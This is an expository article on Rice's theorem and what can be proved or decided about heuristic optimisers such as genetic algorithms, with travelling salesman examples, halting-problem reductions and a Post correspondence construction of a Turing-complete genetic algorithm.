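# Rice's theorem and what can be guaranteed about heuristic optimisers

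## What is a heuristic optimiser, and what would count as a guarantee about it?

A heuristic optimiser is a program that looks for a good solution to a problem without examining every possible solution. Delivery firms use such programs to plan routes, and factories use them to schedule machines. The answers are often good, and users would like to know in advance how good. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what they can know: no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Loscos, Martí-Oliet and Rodríguez (2026), in *Generalization and Completeness of Stochastic Local Search Algorithms*, proved that genetic algorithms, a popular family of heuristics, can carry out any computation, so the theorem applies to them. How much this matters to someone with one optimiser and one kind of problem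 depends on what counts as a guarantee and what it means to decide a property.

### The shortest round trip

An optimisation problem is a collection of instances. Each instance has a set of allowed solutions, each with a cost, and the task is to find a solution with the lowest cost. In the travelling salesman problem, the standard example, an instance is a list of cities and the distances between them. A solution is a round trip that visits each city exactly once, and its cost is its length.

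An optimiser is a program that takes an instance and returns a candidate solution, meant to have low cost. Its performance ratio on an instance is the cost of the solution it returns divided by the lowest possible cost. A ratio of 1 means the solution is optimal, and a ratio of 1.1 means its cost is ten per cent above the minimum.

When there are few cities, a computer can measure every round trip. For n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 of them, which is 3 for four cities and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for twenty. Faster exact methods exist, but the problem is NP-hard. This means that a method that solved every instance in time polynomial in the number of cities would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found such a method, so people use heuristics, which give up some assurance of quality in exchange for speed.

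One of the simplest is the nearest neighbour rule, in which the traveller always goes next to the closest unvisited city and returns home at the end. Suppose four cities lie on a line at positions 0, 1, −2 and 5, and the traveller starts at 0. The closest city is at 1, a distance of 1. From there, −2 is 3 away and 5 is 4 away, so the traveller goes to −2. Only the city at 5 remains, at a distance of 7, and returning to 0 adds 5. The trip has length 1 + 3 + 7 + 5 = 16.

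The shortest possible round trip has length 14. Any round trip has to cover the stretch between −2 and 5, which is 7 long, once in each direction, and the trip 0, 1, 5, −2, 0 does no more than that. The performance ratio is therefore 16/14, or 8/7. Two of the three possible trips have length 14, so the rule produced the only longer one. The same rule would have produced a trip of length 14 if the traveller had started from any of the other three cities.

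The loss can be much larger than a seventh. In *On the Nearest Neighbor Rule for the Metric Traveling Salesman Problem*, Hougardy and Wilde (2014) constructed a family of two-row grids on which the rule does badly if ties are broken the wrong way. Shifting the cities slightly removes the ties but leaves the bad trip in place. Each grid consists of two copies of the previous one with a block of six cities between them. The traveller finishes each copy in the middle of its top row and has to cross half the copy to reach unvisited cities. Each doubling repeats these detours on a larger scale and adds about a quarter to the ratio of the rule's trip length to the best trip length. After ten doublings, the grid has 16,378 cities and a best trip of length 16,378, but the rule can produce a trip of at least 53,245, more than three times as long. The ratio grows at least as fast as a quarter of log₂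 n, where n is the number of cities, so no fixed number bounds it. It cannot grow much faster on metric instances, which satisfy the triangle inequality (a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct way), because Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis proved in 1977 that the ratio there never exceeds ½⌈log₂ n⌉ + ½.

### Search guided by chance

The nearest neighbour rule builds one trip and stops. Stochastic local search instead starts from complete candidate solutions and repeatedly changes them, partly at random, guided by their quality. Loscos and colleagues fit every method of this kind that they know of into a single loop. The program generates candidates, evaluates them and checks a stopping condition. If the condition does not hold, it produces new candidates using the information gathered so far and returns to the evaluation step.

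A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, called "chromosomes", each of which encodes a solution, such as an order in which to visit the cities. A fitness function scores them, giving shorter trips higher scores. The program selects parents, favouring the fitter ones, and crosses them. For instance, it might copy a stretch of one parent's route and fill in the missing cities in the order in which the other parent visits them. It then mutates some of the offspring, say by swapping two cities, and repeats the cycle with the new population. Small design choices affect what anyone can prove about the algorithm. For example, some genetic algorithms return the best candidate of all generations, while others return the best of the last generation and so can find an optimal trip but lose it in a later generation.

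Simulated annealing keeps a single candidate solution, accepts every random change that improves it, and accepts a change for the worse with a probability that shrinks as a "temperature" parameter falls. In ant colony optimisation, simulated ants build routes link by link, favouring links with more "pheromone" from earlier rounds. Pheromone is a stored number that reflects how good the routes using that link were. Particle swarm optimisation moves a set of points through the space of solutions, giving each a velocity that combines its momentum, a random push and an attraction towards better points.

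Random choices can make two runs of an optimiser on the same instance end differently. If we treat those choices as an extra input, the program is deterministic, and each run has exactly one outcome once the instance and the choices are fixed. Loscos and colleagues stress that the unpredictability they establish does not come from chance and would remain for someone who knew every random choice beforehand.

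### What people want to be told

From here on, a guarantee means a statement about an optimiser's results that holds for every instance in a stated class. The class may be as wide as all metric instances or as narrow as four cities on a line. One run that gives a trip of length 16 where 14 was possible is enough to refute the claim that the nearest neighbour rule is always optimal, but no number of good runs could prove such a claim for an infinite class.

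People who ask whether an optimiser "works" may have any of five statements in mind.

| Statement | Instances it covers | Runs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The result is always optimal | Every instance in the class | Every run |
| The ratio is never above r | Every instance in the class | Every run |
| The ratio is at most r on average | A random instance, or every instance in the class | An average over instances, over coin flips, or both |
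| The search reaches the optimum in the limit | Usually every instance in the class | A single run continued for ever, with probability 1 |
| The search reaches the optimum within a stated time | One instance, or every instance in the class | One observed run, every run, or a run with a stated probability |

Some methods always find an optimal route for the travelling salesman problem. Richard Bellman, and Michael Held with Richard Karp, found the best known of these in the early 1960s. The method fixes a home city. For each set of other cities and each city j in the set, it computes the length of the shortest route that leaves home, visits the whole set and ends at j. It works from small sets to large ones, because the best route through a set ending at j must begin with a best route through the set without j. Finally, it adds the distance home to each route through all the cities and takes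 the minimum. *Travelling Salesman via dynamic programming* (Bortin, 2026), published in September 2026 in a library of computer-checked proofs, develops this approach formally. For n cities, the work grows roughly as n² · 2ⁿ, which is about 400 million steps for twenty cities, manageable on a laptop, and about 4 × 10²¹ for sixty.

A bound on the ratio is the usual compromise. In 1976 Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found polynomial-time algorithms that, on any metric instance, produce a trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. The bound stood for more than forty years, and some researchers suspected that no fast algorithm could beat it. In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered it to 1.5 − 10⁻³⁶. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*, report that nobody thinks this figure is the true limit and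 that Klein expects 4/3. The improvement is too small to shorten any trip measurably, but it proves that 1.5 was not the limit. People prove guarantees of this type one algorithm at a time, and a proved r is an upper bound, so actual results may be well below it.

Guarantees about averages are weaker than guarantees about the worst case, and what they cover depends on what is averaged. Averaging over the optimiser's own coin flips, separately for each instance, still gives a guarantee for every instance. But a bound averaged over randomly drawn instances holds only for their distribution, and the optimiser can still do badly on particular instances. For example, *Random Shortest Paths* (2013) proves that the nearest neighbour rule's expected ratio stays below a constant for any number of cities n, when the link between each pair of cities has a random length and the distance between two cities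 is the shortest route through the links. On the grids of Hougardy and Wilde, the same rule's ratio grows without limit. The choice of distribution also matters. If the random lengths are used directly as distances, so that the triangle inequality may fail, the average-case bound that *Random Shortest Paths* cites from earlier work again grows with log n.

A guarantee that an optimiser reaches the optimum in the limit can have almost no practical value. Take an optimiser that draws round trips uniformly at random and keeps the shortest so far. In the four-city instance, one trip in three is suboptimal, so the probability that t draws have all missed the optimum is (1/3)ᵗ, which is under half a per cent after five draws and tends to zero. The same reasoning works for any number of cities, so this optimiser reaches the optimum in the limit on every instance. But with thirty cities and a single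 best trip, the expected wait at a billion draws a second is about 10¹⁴ years. Simulated annealing also has convergence theorems, but Loscos and colleagues note that these hold under strong conditions on how the search is set up.

A promise of this kind is useful only if it states a time. Blind guessing finds the best route within five draws with probability above 99 per cent on the four cities, but comes nowhere near that on thirty. The time bound can be a number for one instance or a formula in the size of the instance, such as the n² · 2ⁿ above. A log showing that last night's run found the best route in ten minutes is not a time bound, though people often cite such logs as if they were bounds.

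### Programs and the halting problem

Each of these statements is about a program. Computability theory addresses whether an algorithm could check such statements, and it requires a precise definition of a program.

A program is a finite text of instructions, so one program can take the text of another, or its own text, as input, just as a virus scanner reads other software. The standard mathematical model is the Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into cells that hold one symbol each, a head positioned over one cell, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. The contents of the tape, the position of the head and the state together make up a configuration, and a computation is a sequence of configurations that may or may not halt.

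A system is Turing-complete if, given unlimited memory and time, it can carry out any computation that a program can. Almost all programming languages are Turing-complete. According to Loscos and colleagues, a genetic algorithm is Turing-complete if any Turing machine and its input can be encoded in the algorithm's starting configuration so that the final solution gives that machine's output.

A yes-or-no question about a set of inputs is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly in finite time for every input. A property is confirmable if some procedure eventually detects it whenever it holds and never reports it when it does not. Such a procedure may never stop when the property is absent, so the lack of a report so far does not show that the property is absent.

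The halting problem is the problem of deciding whether a given program stops on a given input. It matters for optimisers because one that runs forever on some instance returns no solution there, so it is not always optimal and has no approximation ratio that holds for every instance.

Halting is confirmable, because we can run the program and report when it stops, but it is not decidable. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the usual short proof. Suppose some algorithm H could always tell whether program p halts on input x. Then anyone could write a program q that takes a program p as input and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If p would halt, q loops forever; if not, q stops at once. So when q is given its own text, it halts exactly when it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

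Textbooks usually credit this result to Turing's 1936 paper, which is somewhat generous. Hamkins and Nenu observe that Turing designed his machines to run for ever and never discussed whether they halt. He did prove that a closely related question, whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, is undecidable. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and the name "halting problem" comes from the logician Martin Davis.

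It follows that running for ever is not even confirmable. If it were, we could decide the halting problem by alternating steps of two procedures, one running the program until it halts and the other searching for proof that it never will, because one of them would eventually succeed. Some endless runs are still easy to detect. A machine that returns to an earlier configuration will repeat itself for ever, and an observer who keeps a record will notice. Hamkins and Nenu explain that the difficulty lies with runs that neither stop nor repeat, such as a search through larger and larger numbers for one that may not exist.

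Undecidability is a property of the whole family of questions. For one program and one input, the answer is either yes or no, and a person may well be able to prove which. According to a University of Illinois course text, existing programs can correctly test for halting on most of the programs people give them, but they sometimes have to answer "I can't tell".

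## Why can no procedure decide whether an arbitrary optimiser always finds optimal or near-optimal solutions?

Someone choosing an optimiser wants to know whether its results are good. Rice's theorem implies that deciding this for an arbitrary optimiser is no easier than deciding whether a program halts, even though anyone can look at a result. A procedure that could always answer a question about programs' results could be used to solve the halting problem, unless the question has the same answer for every program.

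### The theorem

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) presents results that came mostly from a 1951 doctoral thesis at Syracuse University. In the form textbooks now use, Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property.

A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Two programs that halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs therefore have the same semantic properties, however differently they work. Logicians also call such properties "extensional". *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) uses this term and contains a general form of Rice's theorem for models of computation other than Turing machines. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one does not.

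The properties "returns 7 for input 5", "computes f(x) = 2x" and "halts for all inputs", all examples from Loscos and colleagues, are semantic and non-trivial, so no algorithm can decide any of them. Having fewer than a hundred instructions is not a semantic property, because a programmer can add useless instructions without changing any output. For the same reason, infinitely many programs compute each computable function. *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations* (2017) groups all programs that compute the same function into one class. A collection made up of whole classes is decidable only if it is empty or contains every program.

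Rice's own version of the theorem concerned the set of values that a program outputs, regardless of which input leads to which value. That is too coarse for optimisers, because a program that returned excellent trips for the wrong lists of cities could have the same set of outputs as a perfect one. The version for functions distinguishes between these programs, and its proof is short.

### The proof

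Suppose that some algorithm D decides a non-trivial semantic property P. Let L be a program that runs for ever on every input, and suppose that L lacks P. (If L has P, the same argument works for the property of lacking P, which D also decides.) Because P is non-trivial, some program K has P.

Now take any program M and any input w. The aim is to find out whether M halts on w. Write a new program T that does the following on input x:

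1. Put x aside and run M on w.
2. If M halts, discard its result, run K on x and return what K returns.

If M halts on w, T gives the same outputs as K after a delay, so it has P. If M does not halt on w, T never reaches the second step for any x, so it computes the same function as L and lacks P. Applying D to the text of T would therefore reveal whether M halts on w. Since M and w were arbitrary, D would solve the halting problem. This is impossible, so D cannot exist.

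*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) introduces the argument with the example of adding one to the input. K is a program that returns n + 1 for every n, and T adds one to its input if and only if M halts on w.

Nobody has to run T, and writing its text is quick even if M would run for ever. The proof assumes nothing about how D works. D might read the code, run it on samples, search for proofs or apply rules learned from millions of other programs. The contradiction follows as long as D always stops with the right answer.

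### The construction for optimisers

Always returning a shortest round trip is a semantic property. It is non-trivial because exhaustive search has it and the nearest neighbour rule lacks it, so Rice's theorem applies. Writing out the construction gives a stronger result. We assume the distances between cities are whole numbers, so that a program can compare trip lengths exactly. Given M and w, we construct an optimiser A that takes a list of cities and first runs M on w. If M halts, A lists all round trips through the cities, measures them and returns the shortest.

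If M halts on w, A always finds an optimal trip, though slowly. If M does not halt on w, A never returns a trip for any list of cities. So A is always optimal if and only if M halts on w, and a procedure that could recognise always-optimal programs would solve the halting problem.

The same argument applies to weaker guarantees. When M halts, A's performance ratio is 1 on every instance, so it is at most r for any r from 1 upwards, and its average is 1 under any distribution of instances. When M does not halt, A returns no trips and so has no ratio. A procedure for recognising programs with a ratio of at most 1.5, or at most 1,000, or at most 1,000 on average, would therefore also solve the halting problem. Even a procedure that only had to tell perfect optimisers from programs that never answer could not always succeed, because A is always one or the other.

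### Optimisers that always stop

A practical reader may fairly object that A fails only by never answering, while real optimisers have a stopping condition. Rice's theorem does not answer this objection, because some non-trivial semantic properties are decidable among programs that always halt. For example, we can decide whether such a program returns a shortest trip for the four cities at 0, 1, −2 and 5 by running it on that instance and checking whether the trip has length 14. Rice did prove a version for functions defined on every input, but it again concerns only the set of all their values.

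A small change to the construction removes the objection. Let B be an optimiser that, given n cities, runs M on w for at most n steps. B returns the shortest trip if M has not halted by then, and the longest trip if it has. B always stops, and we can compute a limit on its steps from the instance. If M never halts on w, B is always optimal. If M halts after, say, 5,000 steps, B returns the longest trip on every instance with 5,000 or more cities, and on some of those the longest trip is not the shortest. So B is always optimal exactly when M does not halt on w.

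To prove the result for a bound r on the ratio, we also need to show that the longest trip can be more than r times as long as the shortest. Divide n cities, where n is even and at least 4, into two equal clusters. Let the distance be 1 between cities in the same cluster and n between cities in different clusters. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality. The longest trip changes cluster at every step and has length n². The shortest changes cluster only twice and has length 2n + (n − 2), or 3n − 2. The ratio is n²/(3n − 2), which is more than n/3. B's ratio therefore exceeds r on large enough instances of this kind if M halts, and is 1 on every instance if M does not. So no procedure can decide whether the ratio stays below r, even for optimisers that always stop.

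The same is true of averages over random instances of each size if the longest trip is, on average, more than r times as long as the shortest once the number of cities, n, is large enough. Cities scattered at random over a square meet this condition for every r, because the longest trip grows in proportion to n and the shortest only in proportion to √n.

### Convergence and chance

Many search methods have no natural final answer and keep improving their best candidate until someone stops them. The question is whether they would eventually reach the optimum. Rice's theorem is about outputs, so to apply it we must define the output of such a method. One option is to treat the pair (instance, t) as the input and the best solution after t steps as the output. Reaching the optimum in the limit then means that, for every instance, the output is optimal from some t onwards, which is a semantic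 property.

This property is undecidable even for searches that have an answer ready at every step. Let C be a search that runs M on w in the background. Until M halts, C returns the trip that visits the cities in the order listed. Once M halts, C tries every round trip and keeps the best. C therefore reaches a shortest trip on every instance if and only if M halts on w.

Under a standard definition given in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (2013), a randomised method converges if, on every instance that has a solution, the probability that it has found one tends to 1 as the running time grows. According to the paper, simulated annealing converges, and so does a version of GSAT, a local search for truth values that make a logical formula true, that mixes in random steps. Basic GSAT without restarts does not converge, and neither do most variants of tabu search, which temporarily forbids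 undoing recent changes.

These results concern particular algorithms, so they do not conflict with the theorem. Loscos Barroso, Martí Oliet and Rodríguez Laguna (2025), in *The difficulty of predicting behavior on stochastic local search algorithms*, argue that most convergence proofs treat the method as an exhaustive search, possibly a probabilistic one. Such a proof gives no stronger guarantee than the one for random guessing.

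The theorem also applies to randomised optimisers. A deterministic program is a randomised program that makes no random choices, so a procedure that worked for all randomised optimisers would also have to work for A, B and C. A returns an optimal trip with probability 1 if M halts on w and probability 0 if it does not. No procedure can always tell these two cases apart, so none can calculate the probability for an arbitrary optimiser. Repeating the run gives no new information, because every run of A on an instance is the same. Loscos and colleagues conclude that statistics cannot predict the behaviour of such methods in general. This leaves open how much statistics can reveal about a particular optimiser on a particular kind of instance.

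### Failure is easier to confirm than success

Undecidable questions differ in what a user can still find out. If an optimiser always halts and each problem instance has finitely many candidate solutions, testing can confirm that the optimiser is not always optimal. The tester goes through the instances one by one, runs the optimiser on each, and compares the result with the true optimum, found by exhaustive search. If the optimiser fails on some instance, the tester will reach it after finitely many comparisons.

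No procedure can confirm success for every optimiser that always succeeds. Applied to B, such a procedure would confirm that M never halts whenever that is true, and no procedure can do that for every M. For example, suppose M checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that there is no such number, so B is always optimal exactly if the conjecture is true. Computers have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and M needs at least one step for each even number. B therefore returns a shortest trip on every instance with up to 10¹⁸ cities, far more than any test could include, but this does not prove that B is always optimal.

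If the optimiser might run for ever, no procedure can confirm every failure either. A fails exactly when M never halts, so a procedure that confirmed A's failure would again confirm that M runs for ever. A tester can still catch a program that returns a bad trip, but not every program that never returns an answer.

This table lists what a procedure can confirm about an optimiser for the travelling salesman problem. In the last row, "always halts" means that the program returns an answer for every instance and every number of steps.

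| Statement | Any program | Programs that always halt |
|---|---|---|
| It returns a shortest trip on one given instance | Success only | Success and failure |
| It returns a shortest trip on every instance | Neither | Failure only |
| Its ratio is at most r on every instance | Neither | Failure only |
| Its search reaches a shortest trip in the limit on every instance | Neither | Neither |

For arbitrary programs, every row must have a gap. According to a stronger version of Rice's theorem in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, every non-trivial property of this kind is at least as hard as the halting problem or its opposite, recognising programs that never halt. No procedure can therefore confirm both the presence and the absence of the property. The proof with T also shows that if the program L, which never answers, has a non-trivial semantic property,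 no procedure can confirm that a program has that property.

### What a confirmable property looks like

Rice noticed that some properties are confirmable. To confirm that 7 is among a program's outputs, run the program on more and more inputs for more and more steps, and wait for a 7. The same method works for any finite collection of outputs, or for a list of such collections of which one has to appear. Rice conjectured that every confirmable property of output sets has this form. The conjecture was right, and the result is now the Rice–Shapiro theorem, after Rice and Norman Shapiro. (Rice also wrote that no general method can obtain "any information about the set" from the program. That goes too far, since waiting for a 7 is such a method. It just does not always give an answer.)

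A finite part of a function is a table of finitely many of its inputs with their outputs. A program computes just this part if it gives those outputs and runs for ever on all other inputs. By the Rice–Shapiro theorem for functions, a computable function has a confirmable property if and only if some finite part of the function has it.

Both directions follow from constructions like A and B. Suppose first that a function has a confirmable property but none of its finite parts has that property. We can write a program that, on an input of length n, runs M on w for n steps. If M has not halted by then, the program computes the function's value on that input; otherwise it runs for ever. The program computes the whole function if M never halts, and only a finite part of it if M halts. Confirming the property would therefore confirm that M never halts.

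Now suppose that a finite part of the function has the property but the whole function does not. We can write a program that looks up its input in a table of the finite part while running M on w, and computes the whole function if M halts. This program has the property exactly if M never halts on w, which leads to the same contradiction.

The theorem explains the second row of the table. Any finite part of a perfect optimiser answers only finitely many instances, so it is not always optimal, and perfection is therefore not confirmable. Imperfection is not confirmable either, because the empty table of answers is not always optimal but a perfect optimiser extends it. However, a single answer is enough to confirm that an optimiser returns a trip that is too long on some instance.

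Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield, and independently Grigori Tseitin, proved a related theorem about programs that always halt. If a property of such programs is decidable, then for each program some finite set of its answers determines whether it has the property. Always being optimal does not meet this condition, because a program that gives optimal answers on any finite set of inputs can still give a bad answer on another.

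The arithmetical hierarchy ranks undecidable statements by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate in front of a condition that a program can check. "M halts on w" needs one "there is", because it means that there is a step at which M halts. The claim that an optimiser is always optimal needs one "for every" if the optimiser always halts: for every instance, it returns a shortest trip. For an arbitrary program, the claim needs both: for every instance, there is a step by which the program has returned a shortest trip. Deciding this claim for arbitrary programs is strictly harder than the halting problem, because even a device that answered every halting question could not do it. If a search can lose the optimum again, as a genetic algorithm can when it returns the best trip of its last generation, the claim needs another "for every": for every instance, there is a generation such that,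 in every later generation, the best trip is a shortest one.

### Common misreadings

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives the example of having exactly n internal states. Some Turing machines have this property and others do not, and it can be decided by counting the states. Checking a program's text can even guarantee something about its results. For example, an algorithm can decide whether a program is a letter-by-letter copy of an exhaustive search already proved correct, and any program that passes this check always finds an optimal solution. But the check also rejects countless other programs that always do so.

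Running time is not a semantic property either. Fox points out that pointless loops can slow a program down without changing its outputs, so two programs may compute the same function while only one meets a time limit. Some questions about time are easy to decide. For example, one can find out whether a program halts within 1,000 steps on a given input by running it for 1,000 steps. Other questions are undecidable but need their own proofs. One of these is whether a program runs in polynomial time. Suppose a program, on an input of length n, runs M on w for n steps, stops if M has not halted, and otherwise wastes 2ⁿ steps. It runs in polynomial time exactly if M never halts on w. Andrea Asperti extended Rice's theorem to properties that depend on a program's function and its approximate running time together. *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations* cites Asperti's work as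 part of the search for the boundary of decidable properties.

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether a machine is intelligent. Fox objects that a machine that takes a year to answer each question is hardly intelligent, even if its answers are good. If speed is part of intelligence, intelligence is not a semantic property and Rice's theorem does not apply. The objection defeats that argument but does not show that intelligence is decidable, because some non-semantic properties, such as whether a program runs in polynomial time, are also undecidable.

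The theorem still allows guarantees to be proved for particular optimisers. The 1.5 bound of Christofides and Serdyukov covers every metric instance, and the dynamic programming method of Bellman, Held and Karp is always optimal. But if a computer can check a formal system's proofs and all its theorems are true, the system cannot prove optimality for every optimiser that always halts and is always optimal. A computer can list all the system's proofs one after another, so if every such optimiser had a proof, searching the list would confirm its success, which the argument with B rules out. Bédard uses the same reasoning to show that, for any such system, some programs run for ever but the system contains no proof that they do.

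Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs. Rice immediately added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". A single optimiser may still be predictable, just as people can often tell whether a particular program halts. For any one optimiser, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the correct answer. Finding out which may be hard, as with Goldbach's conjecture, or easy, as with the nearest neighbour rule, where four cities on a line are enough to settle the question.

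Undecidability for arbitrary optimisers does not imply undecidability for every family of optimisers. If a family contains only programs that apply the nearest neighbour rule, each from a different place in the list of cities, the answer to "is it always optimal?" is no for every member, so the question is decidable for that family. Loscos and colleagues likewise note that undecidability for stochastic local search as a whole does not carry over automatically to each particular method. The proofs above rely on optimisers that run an arbitrary program M before or during their search, which an optimiser written to plan deliveries would not do. These proofs work for a narrower family only if its members can carry out the computation of any M using the operations that the family allows.

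## Are genetic algorithms and similar search methods general enough for the theorem to apply?

Genetic algorithms can run any program, provided that their candidate solutions can grow without limit. Loscos and colleagues proved this by designing a genetic algorithm that simulates any Turing machine step by step, using a very simple mutation and a fitness function that only compares strings. The proof appeared in *Swarm and Evolutionary Computation* in 2022, and they posted their manuscript online in January 2026. One lemma is false as stated, but a small change to the algorithm repairs it. It is harder to say how much the result implies about the genetic algorithms that people use.

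### What Rice's theorem requires

The proof of Rice's theorem builds a program T out of M, w and K. To apply the proof to a search method, we need an algorithm that translates the text of any program into settings under which the search gives the same outputs as the program. A procedure that decided a property of the search for all settings would then also decide it for all programs, because we could translate any program and apply the procedure to the resulting settings. The translation has to finish even for programs that run forever, so it cannot work by running them and recording the results.

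Rice's theorem can fail even when the settings cover every computable function. *On approximate decidability of minimal programs* (2014) discusses Friedberg numberings, which are lists of programs in which each computable function appears exactly once. On such a list, the function f(x) = 2x has a single entry, say number 12. An algorithm can decide whether an entry computes f by checking whether its number is 12, even though the property is semantic and non-trivial. The theorem fails for this list because no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and find the entry that computes the same function.

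### A common form for local search

Loscos and colleagues describe the state of a search with five variables: the problem instance, the current candidates, the best solution so far, the numbers that guide the search, and a variable that holds everything else, such as a mutation rate. All the methods share the same loop, but each supplies its own functions for the steps.

| Method | A candidate | Numbers that guide the search | What shapes the next round |
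|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | A chromosome | Fitness scores | The population |
| Ant colony optimisation | A route through a graph | Pheromone | The pheromone, while the old routes no longer matter |
| Particle swarm optimisation | A particle's position and velocity | Weights based on fitness | The particles |

Simulated annealing fits the model as a population of one. The authors also include stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks.

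A model this broad could make Turing-completeness trivial. If the fitness function may be any program, a designer can choose one that does the whole computation, leaving the search to contribute nothing. Loscos and colleagues raise this objection, which is why they built their genetic algorithm from such simple parts.

### A puzzle that records a computation

The algorithm works on the tile puzzle, which computer scientists call the modified Post correspondence problem. Each tile has one string on top and another on the bottom. The player has a finite set of tiles, with unlimited copies of each, and lays them in a row, starting with a prescribed tile, until the joined top strings spell the same text as the joined bottom strings. Such a row is called a match. *Post's Correspondence Problem and Tilings* (Har-Peled and Parthasarathy, 2008) uses the tiles b/ca, a/ab, ca/a and abc/c, written top/bottom.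 The row a/ab, b/ca, ca/a, a/ab, abc/c is a match because it spells abcaaabc on both the top and the bottom.

Other sets have no match. UC Irvine's lecture slides, *Post's Correspondence Problem*, give the example of the tiles 0/01 and 100/001. A row can only begin with 0/01, which leaves the top one symbol behind the bottom. The tile 100/001 then fits every time but always leaves the top one symbol behind, so the row can grow for ever. Ladha and Mulani (2023), in *Post's Correspondence Problem*, call such a lag a deficiency. It determines how the next tile must begin, which makes it possible to steer the row through a computation.

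The tiles for a machine keep the bottom string one configuration ahead of the top. The top can catch up only by repeating the latest configuration, but the tiles that repeat it also add the machine's next configuration to the bottom.

Consider a machine that turns 01 into 10 in two steps. It starts in state s on the first digit. In state s, if it reads 0, it writes 1, moves right and goes into state t. In state t, if it reads 1, it writes 0, moves left and goes into state h, where it halts. If we write the state just before the symbol under the head, the run is s01, 1t1, h10. The sign # separates configurations, and the puzzle has sixteen tiles.

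| Purpose | Tiles (top/bottom) |
|---|---|
| Start | #/#s01# |
| Copy a symbol | 0/0, 1/1, #/# |
| Move right | s0/1t |
| Move left | 0t1/h00, 1t1/h10 |
| Clear the tape after halting | h0/h, h1/h, 0h/h, 1h/h, 0h0/h, 0h1/h, 1h0/h, 1h1/h |
| Finish | h##/# |

The left move needs two tiles because the state letter jumps over the symbol to the left of the head, which may be 0 or 1. This row is a match:

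| Place | Tile | Part of the bottom string still unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | #/#s01# | s01# |
| 2 | s0/1t | 1#1t |
| 3 | 1/1 | #1t1 |
| 4 | #/# | 1t1# |
| 5 | 1t1/h10 | #h10 |
| 6 | #/# | h10# |
| 7 | h1/h | 0#h |
| 8 | 0/0 | #h0 |
| 9 | #/# | h0# |
| 10 | h0/h | #h |
| 11 | #/# | h# |
| 12 | h##/# | nothing |

Both strings are now #s01#1t1#h10#h0#h##. The first three configurations are the machine's run, and the third contains its output, 10. The rest only lets the top string catch up. Rows get long quickly. The three-step machine in IIT Hyderabad's *Post Correspondence Problem*, run on the input 0100, needs 31 tiles for a match.

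The same construction works for any machine that never moves left of its starting cell and never writes a blank, and every machine has an equivalent of this kind. The tiles have a match exactly if the machine halts on its input. In *Verification of PCP-Related Computational Reductions in Coq*, Forster, Heiter and Smolka (2018) were surprised to find no rigorous proof of this in the literature, because the usual arguments leave out the statements an induction would need. They supplied these statements and checked the proofs by computer.

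### The genetic algorithm

The genetic algorithm of Loscos and colleagues takes the tiles as its problem instance. Its population is a single individual, a row that begins with the start tile and one random tile. In each generation, the fitness function joins the top strings into one text and the bottom strings into another, then checks whether the top text is the beginning of the bottom text. The fitness is the number of tiles placed correctly so far. If the last tile fits, mutation adds a random tile after it; otherwise, mutation replaces it with another random tile. The rest of the row never changes, and selection and crossover do nothing. The search stops when the finish tile is correctly in place.

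The algorithm keeps a list of rejected tiles so that the mutation never tries the same wrong tile twice in one place, and it clears the list whenever a tile fits. The start tile cannot be used again, because it would fit wherever the top needs a #. This leaves fifteen tiles in the example, so if any tile fits, the mutation will find one within fifteen draws. Without the list, the search would still find a fitting tile with probability 1, but no fixed number of draws would guarantee it.

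The central lemma is that the algorithm always finds the next tile. According to Loscos and colleagues, exactly one tile fits at each point. With N tiles, the first draw succeeds with probability 1/(N − 1). Each failure removes one candidate, so after N − 2 failures only the right tile is left.

The theorem is that some genetic algorithm can simulate every step of any Turing machine M on any input w. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The start tile writes the initial configuration in the bottom string. Suppose the bottom string ends with the configuration after k steps, followed by #. Every tile covers at least one symbol on top, so after finitely many more tiles the top has repeated this configuration, and the bottom string then ends with the configuration after k + 1 steps. If M halts, the clearing tiles shorten the configuration until only the halting state is left and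 the finish tile fits. If M never halts, the row grows forever. The genetic algorithm therefore halts if and only if M halts on w.

If the algorithm tries the tiles in a fixed order instead of drawing them at random, it becomes a deterministic search that can still simulate the same machines.

### Two tiles that fit

The lemma is false for the standard tiles, because two tiles fit just before a left move. At place 5 in the example, 1t1# is unmatched, and both the left-move tile 1t1/h10 and the copy tile 1/1 fit. If the mutation draws the copy tile first, the fitness function counts it as correct, and the unmatched part becomes t1#1. No tile has a top string that begins with t, so the search rejects all fifteen tiles and gets stuck, although the machine halts after two steps. The two tiles are equally likely to come up first, so the published algorithm reproduces this run only half the time.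 In the example in Harvey Mudd College's *PCP* (2012), three of the machine's four steps go left, so the algorithm has a one in eight chance of following the whole run.

The UC Irvine slides point out that copying the symbol before a left move rules out a solution. A search that never takes back a tile that fits can therefore miss a match that exists. This doesn't affect the proof that the puzzle is undecidable, which requires only that a match exists.

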